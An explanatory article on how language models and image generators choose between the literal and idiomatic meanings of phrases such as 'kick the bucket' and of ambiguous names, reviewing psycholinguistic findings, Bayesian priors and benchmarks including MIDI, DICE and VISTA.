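# How AI systems should interpret idioms and names that have more than one meaning

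## Literal meaning, conventional meaning and what the user intends

Some phrases have a literal meaning and a different conventional one. The standard example is an idiom such as "kick the bucket", a fixed phrase whose usual meaning readers can't work out from its words. Names can have both kinds of meaning too, as "the White House" could describe any white house but by convention means one building in Washington. People usually choose between the meanings without noticing, because they know the phrase and can see what the surrounding text is about. AI systems that answer questions or make pictures have to make the same choice, often from a request of only a few words, and they sometimes get it wrong.

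Suppose a user pastes in a story about a farmer and asks a chatbot to explain the sentence "he kicked the bucket". If the next paragraph describes a funeral, the farmer has died. If he has just come out of the milking shed angry, he has probably kicked an actual bucket. A second user asks a text-to-image model, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to draw "the Bean". This could be a vegetable or the mirror-like steel sculpture in Chicago officially titled *Cloud Gate*, which almost everyone calls the Bean. A third user asks who David Miller is. The name belongs to a South African cricketer, a former mayor of Toronto, an Oxford political philosopher and many people who aren't public figures. The user may mean one of those people, such as a new landlord.

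The phrases in the first two requests can be read literally or conventionally. The literal reading is the meaning a phrase gets from its separate words. The conventional reading is the meaning that usage has attached to the whole phrase, which for an idiom is its figurative sense and for a name is its best-known bearer. "David Miller" has no real literal reading, so the choice is between the best-known David Miller and all the others. In each case the system has to find the user's intent, which is what this user wants the phrase to mean in this request. For a name, that means finding the referent, the person or thing the user means by it.

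### Kinds of ambiguous phrase

Idioms make up a large part of the problem because there are so many of them. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) cites an old estimate of 25,000 fixed expressions in English, which is the same order of magnitude as the number of single words. The paper uses the term "potentially idiomatic expressions" because some of these phrases can be meant either literally or idiomatically. Some are easier to take literally than others, a property that the psycholinguists Beck and Weber (2020) call literality in *Context and Literality in Idiom Processing*. "Take the bull by the horns" has high literality, while "be on cloud nine" has low literality because it is hard to imagine a situation in which a person could stand on a cloud of that name. Grammar sometimes shows which meaning is intended. "He kicked the tin bucket angrily" is about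 a bucket, and so, as Mi and colleagues point out, is "The bucket was kicked by him". With the plain form "he kicked the bucket", the reader has to rely on context.

Idioms also differ in how much their individual words contribute to the meaning. As Milburn, Vulchanova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Native speakers kick buckets, but learners kick doors*, the ice in "break the ice" corresponds to an awkward situation and the breaking to making it comfortable, whereas the words of "kick the bucket" don't match parts of its meaning. But "kick" still affects how the idiom is used. In earlier research they review, the idiom suited a quick death but not a slow one, apparently because a kick is over in a moment.

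A word with several senses is a different case. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and both are ordinary dictionary meanings, so the distinction between literal and conventional meaning doesn't apply.

Names made of ordinary words are closer to idioms, but their literal reading is often true of the thing named. The White House is a white house, so a picture of the wrong building can look almost right. Capital letters help in print, but people drop them when typing in a hurry, and speech has none. Nicknames are harder still because the object usually has a different official name. A catalogue of public art might list *Cloud Gate* without its nickname, "the Bean", and many nicknames are used only within one family or office.

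Philosophers have long debated how a name with several bearers refers to one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes two speakers who have a friend called Boris and also know of the former British prime minister. If one remarks that Boris likes to party, the other can ask, "Which Boris do you mean?", and the answer seems to settle whom the remark was about. On the theory of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, this is because a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker has in mind. David Kaplan held instead that each bearer has a separate name, all spelt "Boris", and that the speaker's intention determines which name the speaker has used. A third view is that there is a single name, which refers to its most salient bearer in the context. This view has trouble with "The other David is not here yet", where the speaker means a David who is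 not the most salient one.

Salience has a practical weakness too. Eliot Michaelson and Ethan Nowak, whose argument about words such as "this" and "that" appears in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, point out that speaker and listener can easily differ in their interests and perspective. This also applies to names. The cricketer may stand out to a system trained on a lot of sports reporting, while the landlord may stand out to a user who has just signed a lease.

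### Two opposite errors

A system can misinterpret a phrase in two ways. It can impose the conventional meaning on a literal use, as when it reports that a farmer who "kicked the bucket" died, although he only kicked a pail. It can also take a conventional phrase literally, as when a user asks for an illustration of "the Bean" for a Chicago travel guide and gets a large legume. Both errors also occur with names. A system may assume that a user means a well-known cricketer when they mean their landlord, who has the same name, or it may read "the White House" as any white house.

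Making a system less likely to read idioms literally tends to make it more likely to read literal phrases figuratively. A system that always read "kick the bucket" as an idiom would never take the idiom literally, but it would misread every sentence about someone kicking an actual bucket. Success on figurative uses alone is therefore weak evidence of understanding, since the system may simply have memorized the phrases. For this reason, Mi and colleagues built their test from phrases that occur in the same grammatical form in both literal and figurative sentences. When nothing in the request settles the meaning, a model adopts its default reading, which can be sensible and still be wrong for a particular user.

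Some of these errors are also harder to notice than others. A user who asks about a sculpture and gets an answer about a legume will see the mistake. But a fluent biography of the wrong David Miller looks much like a biography of the right one, and a user who asked because they did not know who he was will have trouble telling the difference.

### What words mean and what speakers mean

It helps to distinguish, as the philosopher Paul Grice did, between what a sentence means, what somebody says by uttering it on a given occasion, and what that person means by uttering it (Neale, *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*). Saul Kripke gave the example of one burglar telling another, "The cops are around the corner." The sentence means that the police are around the corner, and that is also what the burglar said, but the burglar meant that the two of them should get out.

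"Kick the bucket" can mean "strike a pail" or "die", and both are meanings of the phrase itself, the second by convention among English speakers. *Kripke on Donnellan*, a set of course notes by the philosopher Jeff Speaks, contrasts the burglar's remark with "The cops are inside the bank", which has two possible interpretations because "bank" has two meanings. The idiom is ambiguous in the same way as "bank". A system therefore has to select the right meaning of a phrase and then work out what the user wants by it. Someone who types "Can you draw the Bean?" is asking for a drawing, not whether the system can make one.

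Kripke applied Grice's idea to names and descriptions in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). The semantic referent of a name is what the name stands for in the language. The speaker's referent is what the speaker wishes to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent. The two are usually the same. In Kripke's example, two men see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other replies, "Raking the leaves." "Jones" still names Jones, but in a clear sense both men were talking about Smith.

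Unlike the case of the two Borises, this one doesn't require supposing that "Jones" is ambiguous. Kripke called it "the lazy man's approach" in philosophy to posit ambiguities when in trouble. In practice, a system that only chose among people called Jones would never arrive at Smith. The system would have to notice that the user's other details fit somebody else, and tell the user so.

However, a speaker's intention alone cannot determine what a word refers to. A speaker who points at a picture of Boris Johnson presumably cannot use "that" to refer to a different picture in a desk drawer, even if they privately intend to. A few philosophers accept that the speaker could, but most who tie reference to intention look for some limit. Such a limit helps an AI system rule out some interpretations. "The Bean" may mean a sculpture, a vegetable or somebody's cat, but it does not mean the Eiffel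 Tower without some very unusual context.

### How people use familiarity and context

People resolve the same ambiguities mainly through familiarity with the phrase and the context around it. Early theories treated an idiom as a long word that the reader retrieves whole from memory. Later experiments showed that readers also process the separate words, and current theories combine the two processes. Under the "configuration hypothesis", a reader interprets the words literally until there are enough of them to recognise the idiom, and only then retrieves its meaning. In hybrid models, both processes run at once.

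Readers generally understand familiar phrases faster. They tend to read "spill the beans" more quickly than "burn the beans", a difference known as the idiom advantage, although the advantage fell short in an eye-tracking experiment (Kyriacou, Conklin and Thompson, 2021, *When the Idiom Advantage Comes Up Short*). *The idiom processing advantage is explained by surprisal* (Socolof, O'Donnell and Wagner, 2025) attributes the advantage largely to predictability, because the words of an idiom, particularly the noun, are less surprising than those of a comparable literal phrase. On this account, readers resemble language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text.

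The same phrase can be literal in one context and figurative in another. In *(Don’t) Take This Literally*, Pagliai uses short dialogues in which the second speaker advises a firm grip if one has to "take her by hand". The phrase is literal when the first speaker has mentioned crossing busy streets in Tokyo with a four-year-old, but it refers to guidance when the first speaker has mentioned teaching basic maths to a child with learning disabilities.

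But familiarity can also override context. Before their main experiment, Beck and Weber showed 40 speakers of American English a set of idioms, each after a context that favoured either its literal or its figurative meaning, and asked them to choose the meaning that fitted. The speakers chose the fitting meaning 97 or 98 per cent of the time after figurative contexts. After literal contexts, they did so only 52 per cent of the time for idioms of high literality and 30 per cent for idioms of low literality. So people often make the first of the two errors themselves. The materials may explain part of this result, because it is hard to write a natural sentence in which somebody literally loses his cool, and a separate group of raters found the literal contexts less plausible.

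The main experiment measured the reading times of 52 people. In one example, the context before "break the ice" described either a new schoolboy who knew nobody or somebody cold who was eager to catch fish, and the sentence then continued "with his peers" or "on the lake". For high-literality idioms, people read faster when the continuation matched the context. After a figurative context, for instance, they spent about 572 milliseconds on the phrase following a figurative continuation and 610 on the same phrase following a literal one. For low-literality idioms, a literal continuation slowed readers down whatever the context. After a figurative context, they took 705 milliseconds with a literal continuation and 613 with a figurative one. After a literal context, they took 681 and 616. Context seems to help people towards a literal reading only if that reading was already plausible.

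Second-language speakers, who are less familiar with a language's idioms, seem to rely more than native speakers on building up the meaning from individual words. Milburn and colleagues compared 47 native speakers of English with 48 Norwegians who spoke it well. The participants heard unfinished sentences such as "To get even with his enemies, Chia-Ming turned the ..." and clicked on the picture that completed them best. The choices for this sentence were a table, a car, a key and a flask. Where the context called for an idiom, the native speakers chose the expected picture about 57 per cent of the time and the Norwegians about 45 per cent. Where it called for a literal phrase, both groups chose the expected picture about 74 per cent of the time. The participants' eye movements also fit this view, though the researchers treat them as suggestive evidence only.

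### From a prior to the user's intent

Probability theory offers a way of stating how familiarity and context should combine. A prior is how likely a reading is before anyone considers the context of the request. Bayes' rule then shows how far a clue in the request should move that figure:

P(reading | clue) = P(clue | reading) × P(reading) ÷ P(clue)

P(reading) is the prior. P(clue | reading) is the likelihood, the probability that users would give this clue if they had that reading in mind. P(clue) is the overall probability of the clue, which is the sum, over all readings, of the prior times the likelihood.

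Take an invented case in which "the Bean" has a prior of 0.8 for the sculpture and 0.2 for the vegetable. The user mentions a seed catalogue. Somebody who means the sculpture has a 0.02 chance of doing that, and somebody who means the vegetable a 0.5 chance. The calculation runs as follows:

- Sculpture: 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016
- Vegetable: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1
- P(vegetable | seed catalogue) = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.016) ≈ 0.86

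Suppose that out of a thousand users, 800 want the sculpture and 16 of them mention a seed catalogue, while 200 want the vegetable and 100 of them mention one. Of the 116 users who mention a catalogue, 100 want the vegetable. Users who want the vegetable are 25 times as likely to mention a catalogue, which more than offsets the fact that four times as many users want the sculpture.

This calculation does not change the prior, which is that most people who ask for the Bean want the sculpture. The prior describes the whole population of requests, whereas the 0.86 is an estimate of what one person intends by one request. If the system drew the vegetable in all 116 cases, 16 of the pictures would be wrong. Whether it should draw the vegetable at once or ask the user which one they mean depends on how much trouble a wrong picture and a question would each cause.

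The same arithmetic can produce the first error. If the prior for the sculpture were 0.99, the seed catalogue would raise the probability of the vegetable from 0.01 to only about 0.20, and the system would keep drawing the sculpture for a user who was obviously planning a garden. A prior of zero is worse, because no clue can raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who has decided to call a hedgehog Napoleon. A system that considered only the Napoleons it had read about could never conclude that the user meant the hedgehog, even if the user repeatedly mentioned her spines.

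Language models do not carry out this calculation as a separate step, but at least some of them do something roughly comparable internally. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces how idioms are processed in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that handles text in a series of layers. The early layers retrieve the figurative reading and suppress the literal one, but both remain available in later layers, and a preceding sentence can shift the balance between them. This looks a little like starting with a prior and updating it, but it does not mean that the model's implicit probabilities are good.

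### Three priors that are easy to confuse

The 0.8 in the example was a frequency among users, but a language model learns how often each reading occurs in its training data. The two frequencies can differ greatly because people write about what they find notable. Visitors describe the sculpture in travel articles and photo captions, while hardly anybody records having kicked an actual bucket. Mi and colleagues estimated how common their idioms were and concluded that models may be more likely to get a frequent idiom right, but that there was a trade-off between their performance on figurative and on literal uses. Counts from text can also favour a phrase that doesn't fit the context. In the corpus of American English that Milburn and colleagues consulted, "turned the key" occurs about 0.4 times per million words and "turned the tables" 0.19 times, yet few listeners would expect "key" in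 a sentence about Chia-Ming getting even with his enemies.

How often users intend each meaning of a phrase depends on who they are. A seed merchant's shopping assistant and an app for visitors to Chicago could run on the same language model and receive different requests for "the Bean". The merchant can't tell from the model how likely its customers are to intend each meaning. Someone has to look at what customers asked for and find out what they meant.

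An individual user's habits may differ from those of other users. Someone who has asked about runner beans every week since March probably means the vegetable, even on the Chicago app, but a system can take account of this only if it keeps some record of earlier conversations. The habit is also only a prior, since the same gardener may be going to Chicago next weekend. If the request mentions a hotel near Millennium Park, the system should give that more weight than the earlier questions about runner beans.

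## How language models misread idioms that are meant literally

Large language models know what most common idioms mean. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for the figurative meaning of idioms in 18 languages and dialects, without any surrounding text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer from four options 95 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 89 per cent. Both did far worse when a passage used the idioms literally. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 chose the right meaning for 97.0 per cent of figurative uses and 35.2 per cent of literal ones, while Gemini scored 98.6 and 40.2 per cent. Both are 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced.

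### How the MIDI benchmark works

The results come from MIDI, a benchmark for comparing models. Native speakers collected 2,278 familiar idioms and wrote a sentence using each one figuratively. If an idiom could also be taken literally, they wrote a second sentence using it that way. GPT-5 then drafted short dialogues of both kinds for the speakers to correct. Its drafts in Yoruba, Minangkabau and the Arabic of the United Arab Emirates were so poor that the speakers rewrote nearly all of them. After each of MIDI's 8,378 passages, the model must choose the phrase's meaning from four options: the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

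One of the Japanese items uses a phrase that literally means to sit cross-legged and figuratively means to grow complacent and stop trying. In an example dialogue from Almheiri and colleagues, a speaker whose legs have gone numb from kneeling decides to sit cross-legged instead. The possible answers are sitting on the floor with crossed legs, being complacent, taking credit for somebody else's work and being afraid to try new things. A reader who notices the numb legs can easily tell that the first answer is correct.

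Chinese, Japanese and Russian are MIDI's "high-resource" languages, meaning those with a lot of digital text. The gap between figurative and literal uses was smaller in the other languages. In the medium-resource group, which contains Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic, GPT-5.2 scored 97.2 per cent on figurative uses and 76.8 per cent on literal ones. In the 12 low-resource languages and dialects, it scored 86.7 per cent on figurative uses and 58.9 per cent on literal ones.

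The models did better with more context. In the low-resource languages, the nine models' average score rose from 46.7 per cent on single sentences to 53.5 per cent on dialogues. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) also found that adding a sentence containing the idiom improved accuracy for every model and language tested.

Native speakers of nine of the languages answered the MIDI questions for a random tenth of the idioms and scored 94 per cent on average. The best proprietary model for each language averaged 81 per cent on the same questions, and the best downloadable model averaged 72.

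Gemini fell behind people mainly on literal uses. People scored 97 per cent on figurative uses and 89 on literal ones, while Gemini scored 95 and 59. In Russian, people got 98 per cent of the literal uses right and Gemini got 30. A tenth of the idioms is only about ten for most languages, so the figures for single languages are rough. The people tested on MIDI did much better on literal uses than the English speakers in Beck and Weber's experiment, who often chose the figurative meaning after a literal context. MIDI's passages probably make the literal meaning clearer.

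### What models choose without any context

A strong default towards the figurative meaning would explain this pattern. Almheiri and colleagues tested for such a default by asking each model what a phrase meant, without context and with only the figurative and literal meanings as possible answers. Both answers were correct, so the choice showed which meaning the model favoured. Gemini chose the figurative meaning 89.7 per cent of the time.

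Defaulting to the idiomatic meaning is sensible when somebody asks what "kick the bucket" means and gives no context. It does harm only if the model keeps using that meaning when the passage is about an actual bucket.

The table shows each model's preference and its accuracy on the passages. A positive number in the second column means the model preferred figurative meanings.

| Model | Preference without context (points) | Accuracy on figurative uses (%) | Accuracy on literal uses (%) |
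|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +79.4 | 96.4 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | +57.4 | 84.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +54.9 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-3 (4B) | +33.4 | 32.8 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | +32.3 | 76.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | +14.7 | 29.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | +7.8 | 52.0 | 43.1 |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | −2.1 | 50.8 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (70B) | −5.0 | 48.0 | 38.8 |

Almheiri and colleagues conclude that models with a stronger figurative preference are more accurate on figurative uses and less accurate on literal ones. The table supports the claim about figurative uses, with a correlation of about 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The claim about literal uses rests mainly on Mixtral, which had almost no preference and the best literal score, and on a difference of about two points among the three strongest models. DeepSeek had no figurative preference either,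 yet it got only 38.8 per cent of literal uses right. Across all nine models, the correlation between figurative preference and literal accuracy is about +0.19, which is close to zero and positive, while the conclusion implies a negative correlation.

The effect is hard to see in the weaker models because they do badly on everything. But a model's preference does predict the gap between its two accuracy scores, with a correlation of about 0.87. One would expect this of a prior, which shifts a model's answers from one meaning towards the other, while the model's general ability in these languages determines how many it gets right overall. Mixtral's result also fits this account. It beat Gemini by 14 points on literal uses but lost by 46 on figurative ones, so it doesn't seem to have been better at using context.

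The paper tests only nine models, and the scores of the small ones are inconsistent. Qwen-3 (4B) scored 61.9 per cent on sentences in high-resource languages in a later experiment, but 30.6 in the main results. Llama-3.1 (8B) scored 78.6 per cent on medium-resource sentences in one experiment and 27.6 in the other. These models' scores evidently depend heavily on how the researchers run the test.

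### Could the test itself produce the gap?

Some of MIDI's questions have a flaw that makes literal uses look harder than they are. The researchers wrote the answer options for the dialogues and then reused them for the sentences. If a phrase has several literal meanings, the literal option may not fit the sentence. Almheiri and colleagues say this particularly affects Japanese, and the human scores support this, since Japanese speakers answered 100 per cent of the dialogue questions correctly but only 78 per cent of the sentence questions.

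However, this flaw can't explain most of the gap. If it did, GPT-5.2 would have scored much higher on the dialogues, where the options do fit, but its score in the high-resource languages rose only from 65.1 per cent on sentences to 67.1 per cent on dialogues. Since it got about 97 per cent of figurative uses right, it can't have got much more than 40 per cent of the literal dialogues right.

Comparisons between groups of languages are less reliable because some languages have few or no idioms with literal uses in MIDI. Only about a third of the Yoruba idioms and half of the Minangkabau ones have a literal use. None of the 100 Vietnamese idioms does, so the medium-resource scores for literal uses come from Indonesian and Emirati Arabic alone. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0 per cent on medium-resource sentences overall and 65.1 on high-resource ones, partly because the medium-resource set contains fewer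 literal uses. The gap does not show that the model knows Indonesian better than Chinese.

The wording of the question may also matter. People ask "What does the phrase mean?" when they want a definition, so a model could answer with a dictionary definition even though the instructions tell it to use the context. The human participants saw the same question and mostly took it to be about the passage. A question about the events, such as whether anybody in the passage died, would show whether a model had misunderstood the passage or only the question.

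### Results in English

MIDI contains no English, the language in which most of these models have seen the most text. The DICE test by Mi and colleagues fills part of this gap. It has 2,066 English sentences with 402 idioms, and half of the sentences use the idiom literally. Each idiom keeps the same form in its literal and figurative sentences. "Against the grain", for instance, appears in a sentence about sanding wood and in another about a woman who gives in out of duty. The model has to label each use as literal or figurative.

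The best models in DICE handled figurative and literal uses about equally well. GPT-4o labelled every figurative sentence correctly for 69 per cent of the idioms and every literal sentence correctly for 71 per cent. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the figures were 79 and 80 per cent. Older models strongly favoured the figurative reading. On the same measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 83 per cent for figurative sentences and 44 per cent for literal ones, and Llama 2 70B scored 93 and 25 per cent.

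Mi and colleagues also counted the idioms for which a model got every sentence right, both literal and figurative. GPT-4o managed this for only 49 per cent of idioms and Llama 3.1 405B for 60 per cent, and the researchers infer that the models rely on shallow cues instead of context. That inference goes further than the results support. Llama's overall accuracy was 88 per cent, and an idiom in DICE has about five sentences on average. If Llama's mistakes fell at random, it would get all five right about 53 per cent of the time (0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53), so its score of 60 per cent isn't evidence that it is especially inconsistent.

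There are several possible reasons why DICE and MIDI disagree about literal uses:

- The DICE question mentions both possibilities. A model that has to choose between "literal" and "figurative" has a reminder that the phrase might be literal, and a user's request seldom includes one.
- Mi and colleagues dropped idioms such as "set eyes on", whose figurative meaning their annotators thought no context could override. The remaining idioms are easier to take literally.
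- GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, which average 15.4 words, while the figurative ones come from existing collections and average 28.1. A model might pick up on the difference in style.

So DICE probably somewhat overstates how well models would handle literal uses in ordinary conversation. But it does show that a leading model can tell literal uses from idiomatic ones in English when asked.

In DICE, models tended to do better on the literal uses of more frequent idioms and worse on their figurative uses. This also complicates the obvious explanation for why models default to figurative readings, namely that figurative uses dominate the training data. Mi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the most common phrases used in both ways, but they haven't tested this.

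Working through the problem step by step helps only a little. In *Stands to Reason*, Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) ran DICE on "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and on the ordinary models they were built from. They used the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a model labels every case correctly. Reasoning raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model from 0.816 to 0.857 and that of a 14-billion one from 0.800 to 0.863, but slightly lowered that of a 32-billion one, from 0.873 to 0.866. The larger models usually defined the idiom correctly even when they mislabelled it, so they had trouble applying the definition to the sentence.

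Phelps and colleagues checked 15 of these supposed errors from each of the three larger reasoning models and judged six or seven of each 15 to be valid answers, because the official label was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous. Scores of around 0.87 may therefore be close to the highest that DICE can measure.

Newer data sets also have doubtful labels. *IdiomX* (Sharara and Abi Akl, 2026) used language models to produce most of its more than 190,000 examples, then trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older kind of model, to tell literal uses from idiomatic ones. RoBERTa was right 92.6 per cent of the time and called literal uses idiomatic slightly more often than the reverse. It mistook "He kicked the bucket lightly to move it aside" for an idiom, for example. But its most confident errors also appear to include a sentence beginning "At first blush" that the data set labels literal, and it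 is hard to see how that phrase could be literal. Labels like this one may account for part of the model's measured lean towards idiomatic readings.

### How a model processes "kick the bucket"

These benchmarks record only a model's answers. The "tug-of-war" study by Oh and colleagues uses causal tracing to examine what happens inside a model before it answers. The researchers change one part of the model's internal activity at a time and measure how the output changes, which shows whether that part was needed.

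The output here is the next word of an unfinished sentence. After "He would kick the bucket because he was so", words such as "old" and "sick" imply that the man dies, and "angry" and "mad" imply that he kicks a container. Oh and colleagues built sentences of this form from 245 idioms that people find easy to take literally. With the help of a larger model they chose 20 words for each idiom that fitted the figurative meaning and 20 that fitted the literal one. They then defined two scores:

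- F = the sum of the probabilities that the model gives to the 20 figurative words
- L = the sum of the probabilities that it gives to the 20 literal words

If switching off a component lowers F and raises L, that component was helping the figurative meaning at the expense of the literal one.

The main model in the study, Llama 3.2 1B, splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. In each layer, an attention component updates these lists with information from other tokens, and a component called an MLP transforms each token's list separately. Oh and colleagues switched off one component at a time, only at the idiom's tokens, by replacing its output with an average over all the idiom sentences.

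**Retrieving the figurative meaning.** Only the earliest layers mattered at this point. Switching off attention in layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered F by 0.30 and raised L by 0.16, and switching off the early MLPs had a similar effect. From layer 4 onwards, the same intervention changed almost nothing. The early layers seem to combine the idiom's words and retrieve the meaning of the whole phrase.

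As a check, the researchers used a technique called activation patching. They copied activity from these components while the model processed the idiom, and inserted it while the model processed "He would kick the container because he was so". The model then completed this sentence more as though the man were dying, even though it contained no idiom. On average, F rose by 0.17 and L fell by 0.29, although the effect varied widely between idioms. Copying activity from randomly chosen components had almost no effect.

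**How the literal meaning survives.** The model can predict the last word directly from the idiom's tokens or from the word "because", which comes straight after the idiom and already carries some of its meaning. By the middle layers, the model's representation of "because" is closer to the figurative meaning than to the literal one.

The literal meaning survives mainly through the direct route. To show this, Oh and colleagues replaced the activity at the idiom's tokens with activity from the sentence "He would die because he was so", but left the activity at "because" unchanged. L fell by as much as 0.25. When they instead used activity from the sentence about kicking a container, F fell by no more than 0.10.

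Now suppose a figurative context, "His breath rattled after every step", comes before the idiom. It suggests the man is dying, which agrees with the meaning the early layers retrieve anyway. If nothing interferes, "sick" or "old" becomes a likely continuation. Switching off the early MLPs in figurative contexts lowered F by up to 0.62 and raised L by up to 0.66 (averaged over the idioms, not for "kick the bucket" alone). The model therefore depended heavily on retrieving the stored meaning, even with a helpful context.

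When the preceding sentence favours the literal meaning, as in "The vending machine ate his coins", the early layers still retrieve the idea of dying, but more weakly. In literal contexts, switching off the MLP in layer 1 lowered F by 0.33 and raised L by only 0.09. Switching off attention in layers 3 to 7 had the opposite effect, raising F and lowering L, so in the intact model these layers must push towards the literal meaning. They connect the idiom with the vending machine, which makes "angry" more likely.

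A further experiment supports this account. Oh and colleagues left the idiom in place but made the model's attention there draw on the opposite context, and the model's interpretation moved towards that context. The change happened mainly in layers 2 to 6 for literal contexts and began in layer 0 for figurative ones.

The position of the clue should matter too. In a model of this type, each token can use information only from the tokens before it. The mention of the vending machine can influence the processing of "kick the bucket" from the first layer because it comes before the idiom. If a user writes "He kicked the bucket and the milk went everywhere", the milk comes too late to affect the idiom's tokens, and the model has to correct the interpretation at later words. Oh and colleagues studied only contexts that came before the idiom, so their results don't show how well models make this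 correction.

The study can't establish that the MIDI results have the same explanation, with the figurative meaning coming first and the later correction being too weak. Its four models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, although all showed similar patterns. It also kept only the examples in which context moved the model in the right direction, so it describes how correction works when it succeeds. The researchers also acknowledge that switching off components can put a model into states that never occur in normal use.

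Almheiri and colleagues tried a related intervention to improve two small models' scores on MIDI. They took the average activity for prompts that call for reasoning, subtracted the average for prompts that call for recall, and called the difference r. While the model was answering, they added a small multiple of r to its activity h at one layer:

h ← h + αr, where α is 0.1 or −0.1

A positive α pushes the model towards reasoning and a negative one towards recall. The average gains were between 0.36 and 0.78 percentage points, even though the researchers picked the best layer for each language and task. Pushing towards recall helped slightly more than pushing towards reasoning in most comparisons. A general push towards reasoning is evidently not enough to make these models good at idioms.

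### Consequences for translation

A translator has to choose one meaning unless the other language has an idiom with the same two meanings. If the translation says the farmer died, a reader who doesn't know the original can't tell that he only kicked a bucket.

In 2023, the more common mistake in translation was to read figurative idioms literally. *That was the last straw, we need more* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents TIDE, a data set of 512 English idioms, each with a literal and a figurative sentence. In one pair, a toy falls between the cracks of a wooden floor, and a request for promotion falls between the cracks during a company's restructuring. The paper compares two dedicated translation systems, NLLB and Opus MT, with two general language models, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and PaLM 2.

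The dedicated systems tended to translate idioms word for word whatever the context, so a translation might place the promotion request between physical floorboards. The language models used context much more. Lee and colleagues also had native speakers judge translations of ambiguous fragments such as "had a card up his sleeve", where either meaning would be correct. The dedicated systems chose the figurative meaning only 4 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the language, and PaLM 2 did so 28 to 46 per cent of the time. ChatGPT varied most, from 62 per cent in Chinese to 6 per cent in Yoruba. A model's default reading of the same English phrase can therefore depend on the target language.

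The making of TIDE also produced some evidence of a bias toward figurative meanings. GPT-4 drafted the sentences, and Lee and colleagues found it far more reliable at writing figurative uses than literal ones. They therefore set a stricter standard for the literal sentences, discarding an idiom's whole set if either of two annotators didn't consider its literal sentence literal.

Language models have become better at translating idioms since then, but many of the programs that grade translations haven't kept up. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) tested 11 specialised scoring systems and ten language models acting as judges, all without a correct translation for comparison. For the English sentence "That name doesn't ring a bell", a judge might see one Spanish translation about an actual bell and another that uses the natural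 Spanish expression for a name sounding familiar. Most of these systems scored literal translations higher, and only two versions of Google's MetricX-24 and the language model Gemma-4-31B consistently scored idiomatic ones higher. A developer who uses such scores to choose between translation systems could choose one that translates idioms word for word.

The English idioms in that test are all used figuratively, though, so a judge that always chose the idiomatic translation would get a perfect score. That judge would also give a high score to a translation in which the farmer who kicked a real bucket in the milking shed had died. The test would need to include literal sentences, as TIDE did in 2023, to catch that error.

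## Idioms and comparisons in image generators

Chatbots tend to interpret idioms figuratively, but image generators more often draw what the words literally name. In *Detecting Euphemisms with Literal Descriptions and Visual Imagery* (2022), Kesen, Erdem and colleagues gave an early open-source version of OpenAI's DALL-E the phrase "lose one's lunch" (to vomit) and got pictures of lunch. *IRFL* (2023) describes 345 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion made from 15 idioms or their definitions. Neither generator produced a purely figurative picture from an idiom alone. Of the pictures made from the definitions, 42.5 per cent of one generator's and 11 per cent of the other's were figurative.

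Generators now make much better pictures, but the problem remains. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, September 2026) reports it in five generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. The study covers comparisons of all kinds, including idioms.

### Tenor and vehicle

One of the study's prompts is "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up." The island is the tenor (the thing described), and the dragon is the vehicle (the thing it is compared to). A reader imagines an island with a strange outline, but an image generator may put a dragon in the scene. Other generators drew arrows instead of birds that a writer had called "black arrows", and added wine to a wine-coloured twilight.

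Ma and colleagues call this error "figurative vehicle intrusion". It differs from the two mistakes people usually look for in generated images, invented objects and missing ones, because the prompt does mention a dragon and the generator hasn't left anything out.

The paper also states the error formally. Let C be the set of concepts that a prompt x mentions. For each concept c, O(c) is true if c should exist as a separate object in the intended scene, and G(c) is true if c recognisably appears in the image I. Then:

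FVI(x, I) ⟺ ∃c ∈ C : ¬O(c) ∧ G(c)

An image contains the error if it shows at least one thing that the prompt mentions but that shouldn't appear as an object. In the example, C includes the island and the dragon, and O is true of the island and false of the dragon, so a picture of a dragon on a beach contains the error. A conventional test requires G(c) for every c in C, so a picture without a dragon would score lower.

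The condition is hard to apply because a good picture of this island should look somewhat like a dragon, and someone has to decide when the resemblance is so strong that the picture counts as containing a dragon.

Idioms fit the scheme less neatly than comparisons. In "he kicked the bucket", the bucket is the vehicle and the man's death is the tenor, but no word in the sentence refers to death. A generator can find the island in the text of the dragon sentence, but it can find the death only if it has already learned the idiom.

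### How the VISTA test works

Ma and colleagues collected VISTA, a set of 1,930 figurative prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. It contains 660 similes, 580 metaphors, 300 idioms and 390 "substitutive metaphors", in which a figurative term replaces the name of the thing it describes, as in "the old fox signed the contract". The prompts come from books, websites, older data sets, people and language models.

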